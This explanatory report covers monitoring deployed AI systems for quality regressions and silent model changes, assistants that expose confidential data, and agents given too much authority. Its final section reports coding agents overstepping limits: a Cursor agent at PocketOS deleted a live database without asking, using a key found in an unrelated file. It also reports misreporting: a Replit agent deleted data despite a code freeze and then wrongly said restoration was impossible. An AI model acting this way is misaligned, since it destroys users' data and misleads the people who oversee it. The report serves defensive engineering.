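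User feedback covers situations that nobody thought to test, but it is slow and hard to interpret, because people choose whether to complain and rarely know which server or version answered them. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August 2025, weeks after its routing fault began, when complaints had become frequent and persistent. If a company automatically attaches the time, software version and settings to each complaint, engineers can see whether complaints cluster around a particular change.

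A team that suspects its system prompt can remove and restore the lines one at a time, as Anthropic did when it found its harmful word limit. This method can miss lines that do harm only together. According to Anthropic, the word limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so its measured effect might have been different in another prompt.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

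Two runs of an evaluation rarely give exactly the same pass rate, even if nothing has changed. The number of tasks determines how small a real difference the team can distinguish from chance. For two separate random samples, the usual approximation for the number of tasks in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

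Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 tasks for each version. In the formula, the brackets contain 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311, the squared difference is 0.0009, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84. With the imperfect grader described above, the number rises to about 7,700 tasks for each version.

Suppose that a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share initially affected by Anthropic's routing error, and cuts their pass rate from 70% to 20%. The 20% is invented, because Anthropic has not published the real size of the drop. The average pass rate over all requests then falls by 0.4 percentage points (0.8% of 50).

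| Comparison | Pass rates | Tasks in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, before and after a general decline | 70% and 67% | about 3,800 |
| Whole system, fault in 0.8% of requests | 70% and 69.6% | about 207,000 |
| Whole system, same fault in 16% of requests | 70% and 62% | about 550 |
| Healthy servers and faulty servers | 70% and 20% | about 12 |

The last result is so small that the approximation is unreliable, but a few dozen tasks would be enough. The fault is equally severe for the affected users in the last three rows. It is almost invisible in the second row because the average mixes each faulty answer with 124 normal ones.

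Teams should therefore split results by server group, software version and setting before looking at the average. Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With fifty server groups, a cautious team would divide the 5% limit by fifty, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.29. Each group then needs about 26 tasks, or 1,300 in all, which is still far fewer than 207,000. The split works only if the logs record which server, version and settings produced each answer.

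The other checks also need large samples. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version (a canary), that version answers 1,000 a day. Detecting a three-point fall would take nearly four days, even if the team graded every canary answer and an equal number from the old version. Testing each of fifty prompt lines with the same sensitivity would take about 190,000 task runs, and two or three harmless lines would probably look harmful by chance.

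Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce the number of tasks needed for the comparison. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% newly wrong and 3.5% newly right. Because only the disagreements affect the difference, about 860 tasks, each run on both versions, can be enough to detect the three-point fall. The reduction is smaller if answers vary a lot from one run to the next, and Rane's test showed that reordering requests can change some answers.

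Testing on a modest budget can detect large falls in answer quality but may miss small ones. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker run by the testing company Marginlab, which runs 50 programming tasks a day in the ordinary Claude Code program without adding its own software. With 50 tasks, a measured change must exceed about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold drops to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400. A real fall equal to the threshold would be detected only about half the time. Anthropic's word limit was in place for four days, enough for 200 tasks, so the tracker would probably have missed a three-point fall.

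### Changes behind a provider's interface

A company that uses a model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests, can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can request a particular version by name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documentation of nine model providers and found that all of them offer versioned names. Five of the providers document names that customers can use to request a fixed snapshot of the model, and only two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their general names. The general name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available since May 2024, while the model behind it has changed several times.

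A fixed name prevents unannounced planned upgrades, but other parts of the system may still change. None of the nine providers published information that would let an outsider verify that the system now answering is the one described in its safety evaluation.

OpenAI offered a partial remedy, a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration that produced each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded it 69,600 times between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The four dated model names they tested each returned between 37 and 163 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. An alarm that reacted to every new value would go off constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

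Customers can instead compare the model's behaviour over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the log probabilities of tokens, which some APIs return with their answers. A program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes the request together with other users' requests. The program therefore collects several replies in each of two periods, averages each token's value within each period and measures how far the averages differ. It then repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random groups and measures the same difference. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the two periods do, something has probably changed.

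In a test on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, the method's AUC was 0.915. This means a changed model received a higher score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the method's clearer advantage is its lower cost. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

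The method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial endpoints in a little over four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

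The method detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. The following spring, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprint values under the same model name. The periods differ, but the results suggest that many of the configurations behind those values give almost identical answers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes through APIs that return only text. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but border inputs sometimes produce one of the two and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model usually makes one token more likely, and the other stops appearing. The method finds five border inputs, samples each 50 times as a reference,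 and later needs only three replies to each for a check. It reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the program found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The method does not work everywhere, because about a quarter of the 131 endpoints in a wider search yielded no border input and recent Anthropic models don't accept a temperature of zero.

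A more expensive approach compares complete short answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares the results with an earlier batch. In controlled tests, changes of model family, version, engine and numerical precision all set off an alarm at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. The tests produced no false alarms, but they were too few to establish a false positive rate. In live use, the hosting company Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine had failed.

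These methods look for a change over time, so they would miss a provider that had used a cheaper model from the start. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses that case for open-weight models. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the provider's answers. A different temperature or a hidden system prompt tends to shift all the scores together, so API-TAIL first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that remain highly unusual and compares the count with a limit derived from legitimate configurations.

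Across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed in answers from a cheaper or older model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests per audit, the program detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In two others, the rates were 33% and 42%. The program almost never detected the substitution in the last setting, where the substitute was only the previous release of the same model, with the same number of weights.

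In the test setting where the false positive rate was 6.9%, the program detected nearly every substitution. If one provider in twenty substituted models and the program flagged 6.9% of the honest ones, then among 1,000 providers it would flag about 50 correctly and 66 wrongly. Only 43% of the flagged providers would have substituted models, so a customer should repeat the audit with new prompts before confronting a provider.

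An alarm from any of these methods shows that behaviour has changed or differs from what the provider advertised, but the new answers may be as good or better. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test to decide when to investigate more closely. A deployer can do this by running its own evaluation on the current system and comparing the results with saved results for the same version and settings. The contract may restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that limit benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

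## Assistants that reach data they should not, and the scans that look for this

An accurate answer can still harm the company if the person who reads it has no right to the information. An ordinary quality evaluation would score such an answer as a success.

Assistants and the systems around them expose the wrong data for four main reasons. Some file permissions have been too broad for years, and a good search function now makes the exposed files easy to find. Some companies build their index under an account that can read everything. Sometimes the software does not enforce a rule that an administrator set correctly. Sometimes a database, model server or log is open to the internet, so a stranger can read it without using the assistant.

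### How an assistant decides what it may read

Microsoft 365 Copilot relies on a prebuilt index. Microsoft combines ordinary keyword search with a semantic index, which represents text as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for "staff cuts" can therefore find a plan that mentions only "restructuring". Administrators can't switch off the semantic index, but they can exclude individual sites from it.

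In outline, a question goes through these steps:

1. Copilot takes on the identity of the employee who asks.
2. It searches the company's files and the employee's own mailbox for relevant text.
3. It keeps only the items that the employee already has permission to open.
4. If an administrator has set a rule for sensitivity labels, it leaves out the content of items with a forbidden label.
5. It adds the remaining text to the question and sends both to the model, which writes the answer.

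A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A label rule can stop Copilot from summarising a labelled file even when the user has permission to read it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can read a library of board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. The permission check lets Copilot summarise the papers for this analyst. A label rule prevents the summary, but the analyst can still open the files by hand.

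An ordinary label has no effect on Copilot Chat until an administrator creates a rule that refers to it. Microsoft leaves this feature off by default, and Bertram notes that companies on a cheaper licence need an add-on to use it. A company may therefore have labelled all its board papers without having a rule that keeps Copilot away from them.

Even a working rule has gaps. According to Microsoft, it does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. A labelled file may still appear in the list of sources under an answer, and a name like "Redundancies in March" can itself reveal sensitive information. In spring 2026 the rule applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, two Microsoft storage services. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a planned extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files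 in any location. Unlabelled files need a separate control. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects to release one for its office agent, Copilot Cowork, in January 2027.

### Permissions that were too wide all along

The permission check protects data only if the permissions themselves are set correctly. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, describes companies' permissions when Copilot was new as "an unmanaged jungle" in which files were protected by obscurity. Every employee might have been able to open the salary file, but they had to know that it existed and where to look.

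In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says the designers of permission systems counted on effort to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated. He also reports "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to staff who should not have had it, though he gives no number and his company profits from the concern. Microsoft, which has the opposite interest, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

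The way an employee shares a document affects who can find it through Copilot. Many people share documents through a link that works for everyone in the company. According to Microsoft, such a link does not add the document to the company-wide index, and only colleagues who have opened the link can find the document through Copilot. But a document on a searchable site that is open to all staff can turn up in anyone's answers, so a company with limited time should check its open sites first.

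The lasting fix is to narrow the file's permissions, which blocks both Copilot and the people who should not have access. An administrator can also exclude a whole site from search, which Microsoft suggests only for sensitive material such as payroll. Exclusion works quickly, but anyone who knows the file's address can still open it, and the payroll staff can no longer search their own files.

### An index built under one powerful account

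A company that builds its own assistant usually has to build the index too. An indexing program copies documents from the file store into a separate search service, which does not apply the original permissions. The program needs an account that can read the documents, and a common shortcut is to let that account read every site in the company.

If the search service treats all users alike, a trainee can get an answer drawn from documents that only the board may open. The permissions in the file store are still correct, so a review of them finds nothing wrong.

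Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how engineers kept AI search from showing a customer's highly sensitive files to people without permission to see them. The account that indexed the files could read only the SharePoint sites that an administrator had individually approved. For each document, the program copied the list of permitted users and groups into the index. When someone asked a question, the search service returned only passages from documents whose list included them or one of their groups.

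The filter has to work inside the search service. If the application filters the results afterwards, it has already received the forbidden text and may log it or pass it to the model by mistake. The engineers also identified people by permanent ID numbers, because names and email addresses change.

Copied permissions go out of date. If the indexing program runs at 2 a.m. every day and a manager removes an employee's access to a folder at 9 a.m., the assistant may still quote that folder to the employee for the next 17 hours. The customer accepted this kind of delay. A more cautious company can rerun the program whenever a permission changes.

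Small mistakes can break such a filter. The sample code in Microsoft's article stores a document's groups as comma-separated text, while the sample filter treats them as a list, so the two don't work together as printed. This mistake would probably cause an error or a missing answer, which somebody would notice. A mistake that let too much through would be harder to notice, because the answers would look normal.

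### A correct rule that Copilot did not enforce

By September 2025, Microsoft (2025) had extended the label rule from files to emails. A few months later, a fault led Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled "Confidential" in the Sent Items and Drafts folders of customers whose rules forbade it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | The date from which Microsoft later counted the problem |
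| 3 February | Microsoft issues advisory CW1226324, blames a "code issue" and begins to deploy a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is reaching customers, and dates the problem back to 21 January |
| About 17 February | The news site BleepingComputer brings the advisory to public attention |
| 18 February | Microsoft says that it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix and expects to finish by its next update, planned for 24 February |

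Customers appear to have noticed the fault before Microsoft did, because its first alert began with the words "We've received reports of an issue". Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), also by Redmond, dates the first customer reports to 21 January. If that is right, Microsoft took 13 days to confirm the fault, then found its cause within three hours of logging it. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* says it is unclear whether 21 January marks the first reports or the software update that broke the rule, so the fault may be older than its official date.

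Even specialists overlooked the advisory, which described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and did not mention a data protection failure. Redmond's organisation was affected, and he learned of it from a reader's comment.

Microsoft said the code issue allowed Copilot to pick up items in the two folders despite their labels, but did not explain why. It later called the remedy a "configuration update", so a setting on its own side may have been involved. The customers' settings were not to blame. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) stresses that the labels were in place and the policies correct. Redmond wondered how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since sent mail is an obvious place to look for confidential messages.

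Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and other outlets that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because the two folders contain mail that the user wrote, and Microsoft's documentation lists shared and delegated mailboxes as outside the semantic index. TechRadar presumes in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the same threads, but the user would normally have received those too. Outsiders can't confirm Microsoft's claim, and the company did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations.

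Even if the statement is true, it is about permissions, and the rule that failed was about processing. Microsoft promises that Copilot will not access or use the content of an item covered by a label rule. The permission check already stops Copilot from showing people files they cannot open, so a label rule matters only for items the user is allowed to open. If a failure counted only when someone gained new access, no failure of a label rule would ever count.

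A law firm might want such a rule because it has promised a client to keep certain documents out of AI tools. Microsoft gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data protected by European law out of Copilot's summaries. Without the rule, a user could also paste a summary into a new document that has no label and send it to people who were not meant to see the original.

Microsoft's statement added that its "data protection policies remained intact". The stored settings were intact but did not take effect, and Microsoft conceded in the same sentence that Copilot had not behaved as intended. TechRepublic reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the issue internally and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations were affected. The failure Microsoft has confirmed is that Copilot processed data that Microsoft had promised it would not. This is less serious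 than a leak to colleagues, but it is exactly what those customers had set the rule to prevent.

### Databases and model servers open to the internet

The permission check and the label rule do not protect stored data that a stranger can reach directly. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the public addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in readable form, and gave visitors full control over its contents. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. A company that had sent confidential prompts to DeepSeek could not see or change the setting that exposed them.

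In June 2025, the independent researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found two security faults in McHire, a hiring site built by Paradox.ai, but neither was in the site's chatbot. According to their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the site. The researchers first tried to steer the chatbot off its script and failed. They then signed in to the administration page with an easily guessed default password and found that an internal interface would return any applicant's record without checking whether the account was entitled to it. Together, the two faults exposed the names, contact details and chats of more than 64 million applicants.

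Accounts of the repair differ slightly. Communications of the ACM relays McDonald's statement that Paradox.ai fixed the problem the same day and that the researchers had viewed only five records. The researchers' timeline shows that the password stopped working in under two hours, but that Paradox.ai confirmed the full repair only the following evening. Paradox.ai also called the lapse an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers. Krebs on Security (2025) questions whether it was isolated, citing other recent breaches involving the company's employees.

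Companies that run open-weight models can make a similar mistake with the model server. Ollama, one of the engines in the tests of default settings, initially accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its local interface requires no login. If someone opens it to the internet, for instance so that colleagues can use it from home, strangers can use it too. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs of outside access, such as models loaded from an unfamiliar address. Strangers who only ran an installed model would leave no such sign, so the share of servers accessed by outsiders may be higher.

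Other surveys give very different totals. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the hosts could call tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login page. These totals don't show whether exposure rose or fell, because a count over many months includes servers that were open only briefly, and the surveys covered different software. A server's address also rarely reveals whether it belongs to a company or a hobbyist.

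Censys's repeated measurements are better evidence of a trend. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exposed AI infrastructure Censys found grew by 63% in nine months. Exposed industrial control systems grew by 4% over the same period, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Strangers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week the decoys were receiving requests from 700 to 1,000 different addresses a day. A company that scans its systems once a week would take three and a half days on average to find a newly opened server.

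### How a configuration scan works

*What is AI SPM?* (Stahi, 2025) explains how configuration scans for AI systems work. Stahi writes for Upwind, which sells such scans. The scanner first connects to the company's cloud accounts, code stores and sign-in system to build an inventory of the assistants, indexes, data sources and accounts there. In Stahi's invented example, a company believes it runs three AI applications, but the scan finds 14.

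The scanner then reads each system's settings through its administration interface. It can determine whether an address is public, whether it requires a login, and which account an index uses. It uses these settings to draw a graph in which each person, account, assistant and data source is a point and each permission is a line between two points.

The graph can reveal problems that no single setting shows. In Stahi's example, a public support chatbot's index draws on a storage area that also contains copies of customers' identity documents. It is normal for a chatbot to be public and for its account to be able to read a storage area, but together these create a dangerous path from the internet to the identity documents.

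A rule describes a pattern that the scanner should report. The rule below flags confidential sources that an assistant could reveal to people the owner has not approved.

```
for each assistant A in the inventory:
    askers = everyone who can put a question to A

    for each source S that A can search:
        if S is not labelled "Confidential":
            skip S

        if A filters results by the asker's permissions:
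            reach = the askers who can open S
        else:
            reach = askers

        excess = reach minus the readers S's owner approved

        if excess is not empty:
            report A, S and the number of people in excess
```

Suppose all 400 employees of a company can use its three assistants. Each assistant searches a different confidential folder, and each folder's owner has approved six readers.

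| Assistant | Filters by permission | Employees who can open the folder | Reach | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Yes | 400 | 400 | 394 |
| Projects | No | 6 | 400 | 394 |
| Finance | Yes | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The rule reports the same number for the personnel and projects assistants, but they need different repairs. Someone should narrow an old permission on the personnel folder. The projects folder already has correct permissions, so the company must add a filter to the assistant's index.

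The rule depends on information that the scanner can't always obtain. It needs a separate list of approved readers, because the folder's current permissions are what it is checking. It also skips every unlabelled folder and accepts the assistant's filter setting without verifying it.

A scan of a large company may produce thousands of findings, so the scanner ranks them. Stahi recommends multiplying scores for exposure, data sensitivity and account privilege. If each score runs from 1 to 3, a public chatbot (3) with read access (2) to customer records (3) gets 18 points. An internal test program (1) with full control (3) over made-up data (1) gets 3. The scores are rough judgements, so a team can use the ranking to decide where to start, but it does not measure the probability of a leak.

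Stahi gives no true positive rate, false positive rate or precision for Upwind's scanner. The guide includes a customer rating of 4.8 out of 5, but this measures satisfaction, not accuracy. Stahi advises buyers to try each product in their own environment. A buyer could use such a trial to measure the true positive rate by setting up, say, 20 harmless but misconfigured test systems and counting how many the scanner reports. If it finds all 20, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true positive rate for faults of this kind is at least 86%. To estimate precision, the buyer's engineers could check a random sample of the scanner's other findings by hand.

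### Testing the protection itself

In January 2026, a configuration scan would probably have found nothing wrong with the Copilot rule at any company that had set it up correctly. The scan could have confirmed that the policy applied to Copilot, that it named the "Confidential" label, and that the administrator had switched it from simulation to enforcement. All of this was true while Copilot was summarising the emails. The fault lay between the stored policy and the answer, and a scan of settings does not check that step. Stahi similarly acknowledges that such scans do not test how a model behaves.

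A seeded test instead plants invented data and checks whether the assistant reveals it. Redmond sent an email about a made-up "Project Bunny", labelled it "Confidential" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had already reached his organisation by then. The same test would probably have exposed the fault two or three weeks earlier, because a sent message is stored in Sent Items.

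The test needs a comparison, because a refusal alone may mean very little. Bertram recommends asking the same question before and after the rule takes effect, as a test user who has permission to open the files. Copilot would withhold the content from a user without permission even if the label rule were broken. A fuller test for the January 2026 fault could use five planted items, each containing a different invented budget figure.

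| Planted item | Label | User may open it | Correct result | Result during the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Sent Items | None | Yes | Gives the figure | Gives the figure |
| Email in the inbox | Confidential | Yes | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| Email in Sent Items | Confidential | Yes | Withholds it | Gives the figure |
| Email in Drafts | Confidential | Yes | Withholds it | Gives the figure |
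| File on a closed site | None | No | Withholds it | Withholds it |

The unlabelled email shows that Copilot can find the planted material at all. The file on the closed site tests the permission check separately from the label rule. If a company had planted only the inbox email, Copilot would have correctly refused throughout the fault and the test would have missed it, so the test has to cover every folder where confidential mail may end up.

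The figure should be in the text of each item, not its title, because titles may legitimately appear among the sources. A program can then search the answer for the exact number. A changed policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, and Microsoft indexes new files on shared sites only once a day, so a test that runs too early can wrongly pass or wrongly fail.

After the incident, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) advised companies to test how Copilot handles confidential content in both email and documents. A single test on rollout day would not have been enough, because a provider can change its software at any time without the customer's involvement. A daily test could have detected the fault within a day of it reaching the test account.

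Intermittent faults take longer to find. If Copilot ignored the label in 5% of requests, the company would need to ask 59 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The test account may also behave differently from other accounts, especially while an update is spreading across the provider's servers. Companies can reduce the risk of missing a fault this way by using several test accounts in different departments and countries.

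## Agents with authority to do more than the task needs

The damage an agent can do depends on its authority, meaning the actions that other systems will accept from it, regardless of its instructions. An assistant that can only read files may show one to the wrong person. An agent that can also write files may delete one, and an agent with access to a cloud account may run up a large bill.

Reported cases of accidental destruction tend to follow the same sequence. The task is ambiguous, or the agent meets an obstacle such as a failed login. The agent has access to a credential (a password or key that proves to another system that a request is authorised), which permits more than the task needs. The agent then sends an irreversible command that also affects the backups. Permanent loss requires all of these conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it.

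### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

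According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also worked for every other operation offered by Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Railway's interface accepted a single deletion request without requiring confirmation. The volume held live data, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

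On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the sequence of events but disputes Crane's account of the key. Crane had written that every Railway key gives unlimited access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a key to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's key covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's screens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a key gave it too much access.

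Each account is partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary keys determine where a key works, but Crane also asked for limits on what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live system, the key had to work there. Nothing in Railway's description suggests that such a key could have been allowed to change a domain but not delete the volume.

The two sides also differ on the backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database by 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The copies at the other site had therefore prevented a permanent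 loss. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and a backup that the customer can't see or restore does little to shorten an outage.

In Crane's account, the agent was working in a test environment and left it by using a key that was more powerful than PocketOS knew. Some retellings change the lesson. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that PocketOS ran the agent on live infrastructure and did not keep it strictly in a test environment, so a reader might conclude that a test environment would have prevented the accident.

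When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The agent composed this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the deletion, so it may not describe what led to the command. The recorded commands are better evidence. One of the listed rules forbids irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Railway's interface is not part of git, so an agent could obey this rule and still delete a volume. Crane concludes that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the rules.

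### Which protection breaks which link

| Link in the chain | At PocketOS | Protection that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task or obstacle | A credential mismatch in staging | An instruction to stop and ask, which lowers the risk but can't enforce anything |
| Credential within reach | A key in an unrelated file | A test environment with no live credentials in it |
| Permission wider than the task | A key for domain changes that could also delete storage | Least privilege |
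| Irreversible command | Immediate deletion through Railway's programming interface | Delayed deletion, human approval |
| Backups in the same reach | Visible backups deleted with the volume | Copies under a separate account |

These protections are much weaker if they share a weak point. At PocketOS, a single key gave access from staging to the live system and permitted the deletion, which also erased the visible backups.

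*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, recommends the common rule that an agent never have more permissions than the user it represents. This rule would not have helped at PocketOS. The agent there arguably followed it, because a founder is allowed to delete the company's database. Least privilege is stricter because it limits an agent to the permissions its task needs. The invented example below shows the authority of an agent that repairs faults in a test system.

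| Action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Read logs and change data in the test system | Allowed |
| Delete storage in the test system | Allowed, but the data stays recoverable for 48 hours |
| Read error messages from the live system | Allowed, with a key that can only read |
| Publish a repair to the live system | A person approves each one |
| Change or delete live data directly | The agent has no credential for this |

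The systems that receive the agent's requests should check each one against these limits when it arrives.

A separate test environment needs its own credentials as well as its own data. This is difficult on a programmer's own computer, where keys for live systems may remain in old files and an agent can often read whatever the programmer can. It is safer to run the agent on a different machine that contains only test keys. Railway also offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived keys, which are not stored on disk. The user signs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent can access. The connection limits the agent to a fixed list of tools, but the agent can still misuse a permitted tool, for instance by choosing the wrong project. Abdelwahab's claim that the list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

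Delayed deletion works even when every earlier protection has failed. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website dashboard for 48 hours, but its interface for programs deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay helps only if someone notices in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. Some actions also can't be undone. As Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, a recipient can't unread a misdirected email. A company can hold outgoing email for a few minutes before sending it, but can do little afterwards.

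Human approval also has to come before the action. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving a text message. An agent can also type the name, so only the message to a separate device would be a real barrier.

The hosting system should write the approval request from its own records, because the agent may be wrong about what it is deleting. If the PocketOS agent really took the volume for a staging volume, it would have asked for permission to delete a staging volume, and a careful engineer might have agreed. A request written by the hosting system could state, for example, that the volume belongs to the live booking service and received new data two minutes ago. Companies should also require approval only for actions with serious consequences, since a person who approves 200 harmless commands a day will probably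 approve the harmful one too. Railway's "staged changes" reduce the number of decisions by collecting several modifications into one list for a person to review before any take effect.

An agent may also have authority to spend more than its task needs. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying a failed operation and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was set up to stop it. A fixed budget enforced by the service that sends the bill would have stopped the agent once it reached the limit.

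### Similar incidents, and one without AI

The PocketOS incident resembled a well-known earlier one. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, an instruction known as a code freeze. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin found that it could. The platform had given this agent access to the live database as part of its ordinary work, so it did not have to search for a stray key. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones automatically.

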